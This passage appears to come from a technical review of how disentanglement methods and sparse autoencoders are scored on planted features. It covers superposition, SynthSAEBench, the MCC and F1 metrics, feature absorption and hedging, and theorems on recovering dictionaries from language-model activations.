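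Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentangling is impossible. The result is compatible with the 2019 theorem, because it covers only a restricted class of generators, while the theorem covers arbitrary ones. They also say that VAEs often succeed on synthetic datasets because those datasets directly satisfy the assumptions, which is close to the first reading.

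The two readings rest on the same facts, and the second is right that a method may legitimately rely on a bias. But the benchmarks were used to rank methods, and for that use the evidence better supports the first reading. On the original Shapes3D, β-VAE had a MIG score of 0.60 and PCL had 0.44. After a faint change to the images that left every factor label correct, PCL scored 0.47 and β-VAE scored 0.09. A ranking that reverses like this is informative only for data known to share the original regularity, and Zietlow and colleagues left open whether real data reliably do.

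### What researchers still test on these images

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still test new methods on the same datasets. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports finding all six factors of Shapes3D and beating earlier methods on Shapes3D and MPI3D. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports a FactorVAE score of 0.931 on the crude MPI3D simulation, against 0.410 for the best VAE. These gains are large, but the factors in these images are independent, so the results do not show how the methods would perform with correlated factors. The second paper also tests on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the code can only be checked against attributes that people have labelled.

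Some recent studies use the datasets to test generalization rather than disentanglement. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image classifiers with labels on six datasets, including dSprites and Shapes3D, and tested them on combinations of factor values missing from the training data. Accuracy generally fell as the test combinations became less like the training ones. The complete grid is an advantage here because it lets the experimenters control exactly which combinations are missing, and the classifiers don't have to discover the factors because they are trained with labels.

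Galperin and Köthe (2026) provide the most direct evidence about natural images in *From Core to Detail*. They trained normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose codes have as many numbers as the image, and explicitly added the penalty from Reizinger and colleagues' formula. On CelebA, about 121 latents reappeared across seeds, and 154 did with longer training. The best VAE had about 16 such latents, and flows without the penalty had none. Perpendicular directions therefore give repeatable features on photographs of faces, though nobody has a list of true factors to compare them with.

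On datasets where such a list exists, the results were mixed. The setting that gave the most repeatable features on faces had a MIG of 0.14 on dSprites, while β-TCVAE and a flow with a penalty one tenth as strong both had 0.26. On Shapes3D it had the best DCI score, 0.52, but its MIG was 0.15, against 0.35 for AnnealedVAE. Galperin and Köthe add that their method does not yet work well on data that fall into separate classes, and that CelebA is an easy case because it contains only faces.

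*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) trains a model with weak supervision on one dataset, transfers it to real microscope images whose factors are unknown or only partly known, and judges it partly by how well a classifier works on the resulting code. Accuracy was significantly higher when the model's input was a pretrained network's features rather than the images themselves. Higher accuracy shows that the code is more useful for classification, but not that the model found the true factors.

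## How are sparse autoencoders scored on planted features?

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2b, the list has 2,304 numbers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to split these vectors into parts that people can interpret, and planted-feature tests check whether they find the right parts.

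### Superposition

Many interpretability researchers assume that a model represents a concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its activation space. These directions are called features. If several features are active on a token, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active.

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model may need to represent many more concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term superposition for a network representing more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When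 the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, not all at right angles to each other.

Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with each other. If five directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 makes each of its neighbours appear active at strength 0.31. A network can filter out these faint signals with a threshold if features are rarely active together, but when many are active at once, the signals add up and become hard to tell from real ones.

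### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It has many more latents than the activation vector has dimensions, but allows only a few to be active on any one input. For an activation vector a, it computes

$$f=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, produces the list of latents f. The function σ sets many of them to zero. In the standard version, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent's direction in the dictionary is its column of W_dec. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value, sums the results, and adds a constant vector b_dec to get â, the reconstruction of the activation vector.

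Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\|a-\hat a\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j |f_j|$$

The second term is the L1 penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, which lowers L0. The penalty also shrinks the latents that remain active. If a feature has strength 2 and λ is 1, the loss for an estimate x is (x − 2)² + x, which is smallest at x = 1.5, so the SAE underestimates the feature by a quarter.

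Several later architectures control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest latents on each input, and BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it. Matryoshka SAEs can use any of these rules, but their first few hundred latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages those latents to represent general concepts. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next.

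### Why language models have no answer key

A language model's features emerge in training, so there is no list of them to check an SAE against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes proxies that researchers use instead. One is how well a classifier can identify a text's language or an author's profession from a handful of latents. Another is whether a second language model, given a description of a latent, can predict when that latent will be active.

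Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to write a satisfactory one and worked with three candidates. Someone who could inspect every part of a language model would still have to choose a definition before listing its features.

### The first planted-feature test

The first test of this kind for SAEs appeared in 2022 in a report from the AI safety company Conjecture, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. The team used 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of about five of these directions, with strengths drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Some features were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together. The team then trained a standard SAE on the vectors, using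 an L1 penalty, without giving it the directions.

To score the result, they compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. For each true feature F_g, they took the most similar direction D_j in the dictionary, and averaged over all G features:

$$\text{MMCS}=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j\,\cos(D_j,F_g)$$

The score is the mean max cosine similarity. The SAE recovered the features almost completely when λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3 and the dictionary was one to eight times as large as the true set of features. When λ was too small, the SAE could reconstruct the data well but recover the features poorly, so a low reconstruction error did not show that it had found them.

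The team also looked for a way to choose settings without knowing the true features. They argued that there are many wrong dictionaries but only one right one, so dictionaries of different sizes should agree most when both are right. Duan and colleagues had used similar reasoning to rank VAEs. On the artificial data, agreement peaked near the right settings. On activations from a language model with 31 million parameters, agreement never rose above about 0.4, and the team could not tell whether the SAE had found the model's features.

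Conjecture's team pointed out that their score ignores redundant copies in the dictionary. The score also lets one latent count as the best match for several features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the nearest-latent rule, in a harder test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

### How SynthSAEBench makes its data

Most planted-feature tests after 2022 were small and built for a single paper. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proposed a larger standard test with 16,384 features, each a vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions. The directions start random, and a short optimisation then pushes them further apart. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15, ignoring sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size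 of Gemma-2-2b.

The simulator makes each activation vector in four steps:

1. **Choose which features fire.** It draws one normally distributed number per feature, and the feature fires if the number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds produce uneven firing rates, which the benchmark sets between 40% of samples for the most common feature and 0.05% for the rarest. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
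2. **Choose how strongly they fire.** Average strengths run from 5 for the most common features down to 4 for the rarest, with random variation around each average.
3. **Apply the hierarchy.** The simulator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which each feature has up to four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of a parent can fire at a time. If "animal" is the parent, "dog" and "bird" could be two of its children. A child also fires more strongly when its parent does.
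4. **Add everything up.** The activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant vector.

The simulator raises the child features' base firing rates to make up for the samples in which the hierarchy switches them off. On average, 34 features are active in a sample.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. An SAE of this size has a latent for at most a quarter of the features. They chose this size because they expect an SAE trained on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

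### Three scores

**Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).** This score pairs latents with planted features one to one. With L latents and N features, it finds the pairing with the highest total similarity and reports the average:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}|w_j\cdot d_i|$$

Here w_j is the direction of latent j, d_i is the direction of feature i, both have length 1, and M is a one-to-one pairing. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. SynthSAEBench takes this score from *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which adapted it from independent component analysis. The earlier MCC, which Khemakhem and colleagues used to check their identifiability theorem, correlates the values of a latent with the values of a source over many samples. The SAE version compares only directions, so it does not depend on when a latent fires.

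The **F1 score** measures how well a latent's firing matches a planted feature's, which MCC leaves out. The benchmark matches each latent to the planted feature with the most similar direction and treats the latent as an on/off detector of that feature. Suppose the feature fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and the latent fires on 150, including 90 of those 100. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 0.6. Its recall, the share of the feature's firings that it catches, is 0.9. F1 combines them as 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72, and the benchmark averages this over all latents. Several latents can match the same feature here, so the benchmark also reports how many different features the latents cover.

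**Explained variance** is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. Unlike the other two scores, it does not use the planted features, so researchers can also calculate it on a language model.

Chanin built an oracle whose directions are the first 4,096 planted features and whose latents are their exact strengths. It scores 1 on MCC and F1 by construction, because neither metric penalises an SAE for the other 12,288 features, which it has no latents for. Its explained variance is below 1 because those features still contribute to the activations.

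### MCC on three features

In this invented example, three planted features point along perpendicular axes, and an SAE has learned three latents with the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarities are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Latent B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of the six ways to pair them, matching A with feature 2, B with feature 1 and C with feature 3 gives the highest total, 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2, so MCC is 2.2 / 3 = 0.73. Matching A with feature 1, its closest feature, gives at most 0.8 + 0 + 1 = 1.8, because B and C are both perpendicular to feature 2. The 2022 score would be (0.8 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.8, because it counts latent A for both feature 1 and feature 2.

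A different SAE could get the same MCC by learning features 1 and 3 exactly and almost missing feature 2, with a similarity of 0.2. That SAE has two latents a researcher could rely on, whereas the one in the table has only one. Reporting how the individual similarities are distributed helps show this difference.

### How the two kinds of test correspond

| Image benchmarks | Planted-feature tests |
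|---|---|
| Factor of variation | Planted feature |
| Latent | Latent and its dictionary direction |
| Regularization strength | L0 |
| Dataset, such as dSprites | Simulator, such as SynthSAEBench |
| MIG or DCI | MCC or F1 |

The image benchmarks are only loosely comparable to tests on planted features. The models in the large image study had ten latents for three to seven factors, so every factor could have its own latent, whereas most features in SynthSAEBench cannot. A factor also has a value in every image (every shape has a size, for example), while a planted feature is usually off.

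A simulated activation is a plain sum of directions, whereas the images are a complicated function of their factors. The simulated data therefore lack the nonlinear mixing that the 2019 theorem relies on, and they have exactly the form an SAE's decoder can produce. For this reason, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement and argue that an architecture that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model.

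A VAE learns its own code from images, whereas an SAE on a language model re-encodes representations the model has already learned. Planted-feature tests use synthetic activations instead of a language model's, so their designers have to guess what real activations are like. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, or how correlated or hierarchical they should be.

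L0 is easier to compare across SAE architectures than regularization strength is across image disentanglement methods, because L0 always counts active latents. SynthSAEBench adjusts the penalty during training so that each SAE reaches a chosen L0.

### When recovery scores mislead

MCC, DCI and R² all involve assumptions about the data and the code. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that each can give a high score to a bad code and a low score to a good one. Like Carbonneau and colleagues, they constructed the codes directly, so any failure came from the score, not from training. Their MCC is the older version, which correlates values. Their R² measures how well a regression predicts the true factors from the code, so it differs from explained variance.

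**MCC** assumes one latent per factor and plenty of samples. With too few samples it can be too high, because unrelated variables usually show small correlations by chance and the pairing step picks the largest. A code of pure random noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples. MCC can also be too low when each factor is spread over several latents. In constructed codes with two latents per factor, for example a sine and a cosine, MCC was about 0.85. With ten latents per factor it fell to about 0.65, although the factors could still be recovered completely.

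**DCI Disentanglement** can be too high when a code has many latents. When every latent was a linear mixture of the factors, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though the factors were no better separated. When the code had as many latents as factors, moderate linear mixing pushed DCI close to 0, although no information was lost. That low score is correct if the aim is one factor per latent, but it is a false negative if the theorem being tested guarantees recovery only up to a linear mixture.

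**R²** is 1 for the code that holds the sum and the difference of two positions, because a regression can undo linear mixing. This is a false positive if the goal is separate latents. R² can also be below 1 for a code that has lost no information. For example, if a circuit is described by ten quantities and one of them, voltage, is always current times resistance, a code that keeps the other nine contains everything. The regression in Joshi and colleagues' test did not detect such a relationship, so R² was about 9/10.

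Correlation between factors can also raise MCC even when the latents are just as mixed. Suppose each of two latents holds one factor plus half of the other. Using Joshi and colleagues' formula, each latent's correlation with its main factor is 0.89 if the factors are independent, but 0.99 if the factors have a correlation of 0.9.

The SAE version of MCC compares directions rather than values, so this does not affect it directly. But it has a similar problem when the planted directions are close together. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) tests SAEs on 16 features in eight dimensions, and in one setting gives every feature a large component along a shared direction. By a rough calculation, a single latent along that shared direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with all 16 features. The paper therefore compares methods only within each setting.

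Chance matches also affect the SAE version of the score, but there the effect depends on the number of dimensions rather than the number of samples. In the 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench, a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of the 16,384 planted features, so a dictionary of random directions would score about 0.15. Random directions score much higher in small tests. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in eight dimensions and reported an MCC of 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard SAE. A rough calculation suggests that 16 random directions would score around 0.6 in that test, so the standard SAE may have recovered almost nothing. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code of the same size next to every result.

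## Can sparsity single out the planted features?

An SAE trains without access to the planted directions, so it can recover them only if they score better on its training objective than other dictionaries do. For image factors, Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many alternatives that mix the factors fit the data equally well. Planted features may have the same problem.

Their theorem does not apply directly to simulated activations, because it relies on nonlinear mixing and continuously varying factors. These activations are plain sums, and a planted feature is exactly zero on most inputs.

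A linear version of the ambiguity remains, because rotating all the directions in a dictionary and applying the matching rotation to the latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged. (Some rotated latents would be negative, so an SAE with ReLU needs extra latents with the opposite directions.) Only the sparsity of the code can therefore distinguish the planted dictionary from its rotations.

### Two independent features

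If two planted features have perpendicular directions and each fires independently on 1% of inputs, the planted dictionary uses one latent per active feature, an average of 0.02 latents per input. Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees puts each feature halfway between two of the new directions, so reconstructing it takes two latents, and the average rises to about 0.04. The L1 penalty also rises, because a feature of strength 1 now needs two latents at 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total.

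This advantage depends on the features being rare. If each feature fires with probability p and at varying strengths, the rotated dictionary uses 2 − p times as many latents as the planted one. The ratio is 1.99 when p is 1%, 1.1 when p is 90%, and 1 when the features are always on, as image factors are.

The advantage is also weak for small errors. A rotation of one degree raises the L1 penalty by only 1.7%, and an SAE with a threshold could switch off the faint second latent, adding about 0.0003 to the squared error. In practice, sparsity therefore determines the directions only approximately.

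Gribonval and Schnass proved a general result of this kind in *Dictionary Identification* (2009). They considered K directions in K dimensions. Each direction is active in a sample with probability p, independently of the others, and has a normally distributed strength when active. They looked for the dictionary with the smallest total L1 penalty among all those that reproduce the samples exactly.

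Tilting a dictionary direction away from a planted feature turns on latents in samples where they were zero, which increases the sparsity penalty. In other samples, the tilt can reduce the penalty. If latents turn on in enough samples, every small tilt increases the total penalty.

The true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability if its directions don't overlap too much. This holds if, for every direction, the square root of the sum of its squared cosine similarities with the others is below 1 − p by a margin that shrinks as the number of samples grows. The number of samples required grows only like K log K.

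The theorem guarantees only a local minimum, so training could still settle somewhere else. In two-dimensional experiments with few active features and little overlap, Gribonval and Schnass found no other minima, but they did not prove that there are none. They also left open the cases of noisy data and of more directions than dimensions, which is the case SAEs are designed for. The theorem requires the largest overlap figure to be below 1, but for the planted features of SynthSAEBench, which have 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, it must be at least 4.5 however the directions are arranged.

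### When the sparser dictionary is the wrong one

Sparsity can favour the wrong dictionary when features form a hierarchy, as many do in SynthSAEBench. Suppose a parent feature fires on 10% of inputs and its child fires on a quarter of those. Each has strength 1 whenever it fires, and their directions are perpendicular. The planted dictionary has one latent for each feature, so both latents are active when the child fires. An alternative dictionary has one latent for "parent alone" and another, pointing along the sum of the two directions, for "parent with child", so it never needs more than one active latent.

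| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, planted dictionary | Active latents, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 7.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent with child | 2.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.125 | 0.1 |

Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct every input exactly, but the alternative is sparser. If all directions have length 1, it also has a lower L1 penalty, 0.110 against 0.125. An SAE that minimised its loss perfectly would therefore learn the wrong dictionary. Its MCC would be 0.85 because the combined latent has a similarity of only 0.71 with the child. Its parent latent would also miss a quarter of the parent's firings.

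Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. They proved that an SAE can reach it gradually. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The child's dictionary direction gains δ times the parent's direction, and the parent's encoder loses δ times the child's. When both features fire, the parent latent is 1 − δ and the child latent is 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every δ. The total activity on those inputs is 2 − δ, so the penalty keeps falling until absorption is complete. In the proof, the child's direction grows longer as δ rises, which slightly exaggerates this fall. With the length fixed at 1, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41.

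In a simulation with four perpendicular features and four latents, the SAE recovered all four features when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only alongside another, feature absorption occurred in that pair, but the SAE still learned the other two correctly.

Full absorption needs the parent and child features to fire in a fixed ratio, because a single latent can represent only one ratio. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical input with both features, adding to what the child latent supplied. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. Weaker absorption also appeared when the child fired without its parent 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy.

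The team found a clear example of absorption in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2b. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a small component along the "starts with S" direction, and removing that component eliminated most of the latent's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE the team tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones.

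### A general test for stable features

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a condition that explains both worked examples. It applies to any dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, whatever process produced the data. Roughly, while one latent is off, the others must still vary widely enough, and the required range depends on the angles between the directions.

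Independent features meet the condition easily, because switching one off does not restrict the other. A parent and child fail it because the child is always off when the parent is off, so it does not vary there. Dorrell shows that such a pair is unstable unless their directions coincide. The features "parent alone" and "parent with child" never fire together, and such mutually exclusive features are stable if each is off at least half the time. Dorrell explains feature splitting in the same way. When a wider SAE replaces a latent for mathematics with separate latents for geometry and topology, it turns a hierarchy into exclusive categories.

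With enough latents, sparsity can fail to single out even independent features. In the first example, both features fire together on one input in 10,000. A third latent pointing along their sum would represent that input with a sparsity penalty of 1.41 instead of 2. Dorrell extends this argument to very wide dictionaries, where one optimal solution has a separate latent for every data point, or for every group of points that lie in the same direction from the centre. Sparsity therefore favours the planted features only when there are too few latents to give rare combinations their own.

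Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code, which were unlike its training data. The result suggests that real SAEs reach solutions of this form, but it is not evidence that their latents are the model's features, since absorbed latents also satisfy the condition. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derived it for the L1 penalty without the limits that a simple encoder imposes, so it may not describe a TopK SAE exactly.

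### Too few latents

Absorption requires the SAE to have a latent for each feature. If it has only one for the pair, a different problem appears. Suppose this latent points exactly along the parent from the earlier example. It misses the child on 2.5% of inputs, so its average squared error is 0.025. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.017. The tilted latent fires on the same inputs, so L0 stays at 0.1 and limiting the number of active latents does not prevent the tilt.

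Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this error in *Feature Hedging* and traced it to the reconstruction term of the loss. Squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones, so a latent that partly covers two features can have a lower reconstruction loss than one that covers a single feature perfectly. In their simulation, the parent fired on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. The latent's similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, close to the 0.24 that the calculation above gives for those rates.

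Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. When two features were more likely to fire together, a single latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty. A stronger penalty prevented this, because the mixed latent also fired when only the second feature was present, which increased the penalty. When the features tended not to fire together, the latent picked up a negative component of the second feature, and increasing the penalty did not help. In both cases, an SAE with two latents learned the right directions. The single latent avoided mixing the features only when they were independent, and even then the SAE's constant vector took on part of the feature that had no latent.

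Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Researchers measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old latents moved along the new directions. On Gemma-2-2b, the movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above chance at 65,536. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off. Making the first group of latents reconstruct the input on its own discourages absorption, but that group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so it hedges more.

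Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately built the conditions for both errors into SynthSAEBench. An SAE that minimised its loss perfectly on this benchmark would probably still score an MCC below 1. A low score could therefore come from poor training or from successful training on an objective whose best solution differs from the planted features.

### What the recovery theorems require

Three recent papers give guarantees for SAEs themselves, each under different conditions.

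*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs trained only to reconstruct, with the same weights in the encoder and decoder. It concludes that such SAEs generally fail to recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse. As the probability that each feature is off approaches 1, the true dictionary becomes an optimal solution. It is the only one, apart from reordering, if there are exactly as many latents as features. The proof assumes that the features are independent and that their directions are all at least 90 degrees apart.

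Their negative result is narrower than it sounds. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two features point in opposite directions. These two largely cancel, and the SAE reports 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strengths are wrong, but the dictionary is exactly right, so the SAE's MCC would be 1. No method could recover the true strengths from that activation vector alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector.

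The positive result is also narrow because of its condition on angles. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart. In 768 dimensions that limit is 1,536, less than a tenth of the number of features in SynthSAEBench.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow many more features than dimensions. Their first theorem shows when the data determine the features at all. It requires that:

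- each input contains at most a small, fixed number of features;
- features have substantial strength, on average, when they are present;
- for any two of the n features, the share of one's occurrences in which the other is also active is far below 1/√n;
- the directions are nearly perpendicular.

Any other dictionary that reproduces the data and meets these conditions must then closely match the true one or split some of the true features into several.

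The third condition, the limit on co-occurrence, is hard to meet. For the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench, the limit is 1/128, or 0.8%, but a parent feature is present every time its child is. Even without hierarchy, the benchmark's most common feature fires on 40% of inputs, so it would accompany most other features about 40% of the time. In the paper's simulation with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit. In the parent-and-child example, no candidate meets all the conditions. The planted pair exceeds the co-occurrence limit. The absorbed pair never fires together, but its directions are only 45 degrees apart, so it breaks the condition on angles.

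A second theorem covers training. Chen and colleagues modified the usual algorithm by giving each latent a bias that keeps it off on most inputs. For the proof, they fixed this bias and scaled down the SAE's output so that the latents learn independently. If features occur at similar rates, are strong enough and have random directions, and there are enough latents, then with high probability every feature ends up with a latent pointing almost exactly along it. If latents fire on 1% of inputs and each input contains three equally strong features, the theorem requires roughly a million latents per feature. Far fewer were enough in the team's experiments, which they attribute to latents steering each other away from features that are already covered. The proof leaves out this effect.

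Because nobody knows a language model's true features, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and latent values, apart from order and sign.

They first proved that a stable dictionary is not enough, because some dictionaries allow several equally sparse codes for the same input. For example, take directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane. The point (2, 1) is two units along the first direction plus one along the third, but it is also one unit along the first plus 1.41 along the second. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so they score equally on a TopK SAE's objective.

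Their positive theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs agree more and more closely as their reconstruction error shrinks. Both SAEs must reconstruct nearly every input well. For any two observed inputs, the latents active on either one must have directions close to perpendicular to each other, and their strengths must vary enough. Every latent must also have pairs of inputs that share it and no other latent. Locatello's earlier work on pairs of images used almost the same condition to separate image factors.

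The condition on shared latents rules out a faithful code for a hierarchy, because any two inputs that contain the child also contain its parent. An absorbed code can satisfy the condition, so two SAEs could agree closely on an absorbed dictionary. Nelson and colleagues treat agreement only as a prerequisite for finding true features.

Their simulations used 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with no hierarchy. The average similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.61 for TopK. It rose to 0.999 for a version that allows negative latents, has a more powerful encoder and adds a penalty for overlapping directions. Part of the gap came from the test's design, since the planted strengths could be negative and TopK latents cannot be. Allowing negative latents alone raised the similarity to 0.94. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the full version did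 no better than TopK.

### Sparsity as an inductive bias

Sparsity is an inductive bias, so it favours the right dictionary only if the data suit it. In a planted-feature test, the experimenter decides whether they do. Independent, rare features with nearly perpendicular directions satisfy most of the conditions above. A good score on such data shows that an SAE can exploit sparsity when sparsity favours the right dictionary.

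For a language model, the same conditions are claims about how the model represents concepts, and some of them look doubtful. The absorption on "short" is hard to explain unless the model has a first-letter feature that overlaps with features for particular words. Researchers can measure how often an SAE's latents fire together, but absorption removes the co-occurrence they would be looking for, so a trained SAE can appear to satisfy the conditions when the model's own features do not.

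## On planted features, what decides a sparse autoencoder's score?

Two planted-feature experiments from 2026 gave Matryoshka SAEs opposite rankings. Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka recovered less than a tenth of the features in their own simulator, far behind TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it recovered features better than four other architectures on SynthSAEBench. The experiments differ in their data, the number of latents, the scores and the architectures compared, and any of these differences could have changed the ranking.

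### Independent features and ideal settings

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, usually at a strength close to 1, and each input contained 20 of them on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. Both settings matched the data exactly, which nobody could arrange for a language model. The task was difficult because there were 32 features per dimension, whereas earlier simulators typically had about two.

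The team trained four architectures on two versions of the data. In one, every feature fires on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, firing rates range from about 6% down to about one input in 300,000. The table shows how many features the SAEs recovered:

| | Equal firing rates | Uneven firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
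| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The BatchTopK count includes features whose closest latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8. By a rough calculation, the closest of 3,200 random directions would have an average similarity of about 0.34, so the threshold is far above chance. The three failing architectures still had an explained variance of about 0.67 with equal rates, and all four had about 0.71 with uneven rates.

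When features fired at uneven rates, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. This adds little reconstruction error, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings and the most common 43% for about 99%. The recovery score weights a feature that fires once in 300,000 inputs the same as one that fires on 6% of inputs, so it can be low even if the SAE has learned most of what affects its training loss.

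Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this explanation. The number of active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so BatchTopK, which also lets the number of active latents vary, should suit the data better. TopK's advantage despite this suggests that the two architectures differ more in how training proceeds than in which dictionary fits best. Korznikov and colleagues call the advantage an artifact of the simplified setup because it did not carry over to a language model's activations.

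### Hierarchical features and too few latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained standard L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench, whose features are partly hierarchical and correlated. Each SAE had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. They tried L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each.

Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, although it reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but did poorly on MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK fell between these two and scored similarly, with nearly identical F1 at an L0 of 20 and 25.

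To see how much better a detector could do, the team trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using 2 million activations labelled with the features that were firing. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain enough information for a linear detector to identify these features. The SAEs score lower because they have to find the features without labels.

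In the 3,200-feature simulator, an encoder that reads each feature once, as most SAEs do, would often switch on the wrong latents even if it had the exact planted directions. When 20 features of strength 1 share 100 dimensions, their overlaps give each inactive feature a random apparent strength with a standard deviation of about 0.48. On a typical input, around 50 inactive features would look stronger than a typical active one. In SynthSAEBench, the same interference has a standard deviation of about 1, but active features have strengths of 4 to 5, so fewer than one inactive feature per input would look that strong. TopK's 99.9% on the simulator measures only directions, and its F1 would probably have been much lower.

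### How the wrong dictionary can reconstruct well

The gap between reconstruction and recovery is even wider in a third simulator. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight active per input, and trained standard L1 SAEs with 256 or 512 latents. Some features formed parent-and-child pairs. The experiment covered ten combinations of penalty, dictionary size and share of paired features, with 20 random initialisations each.

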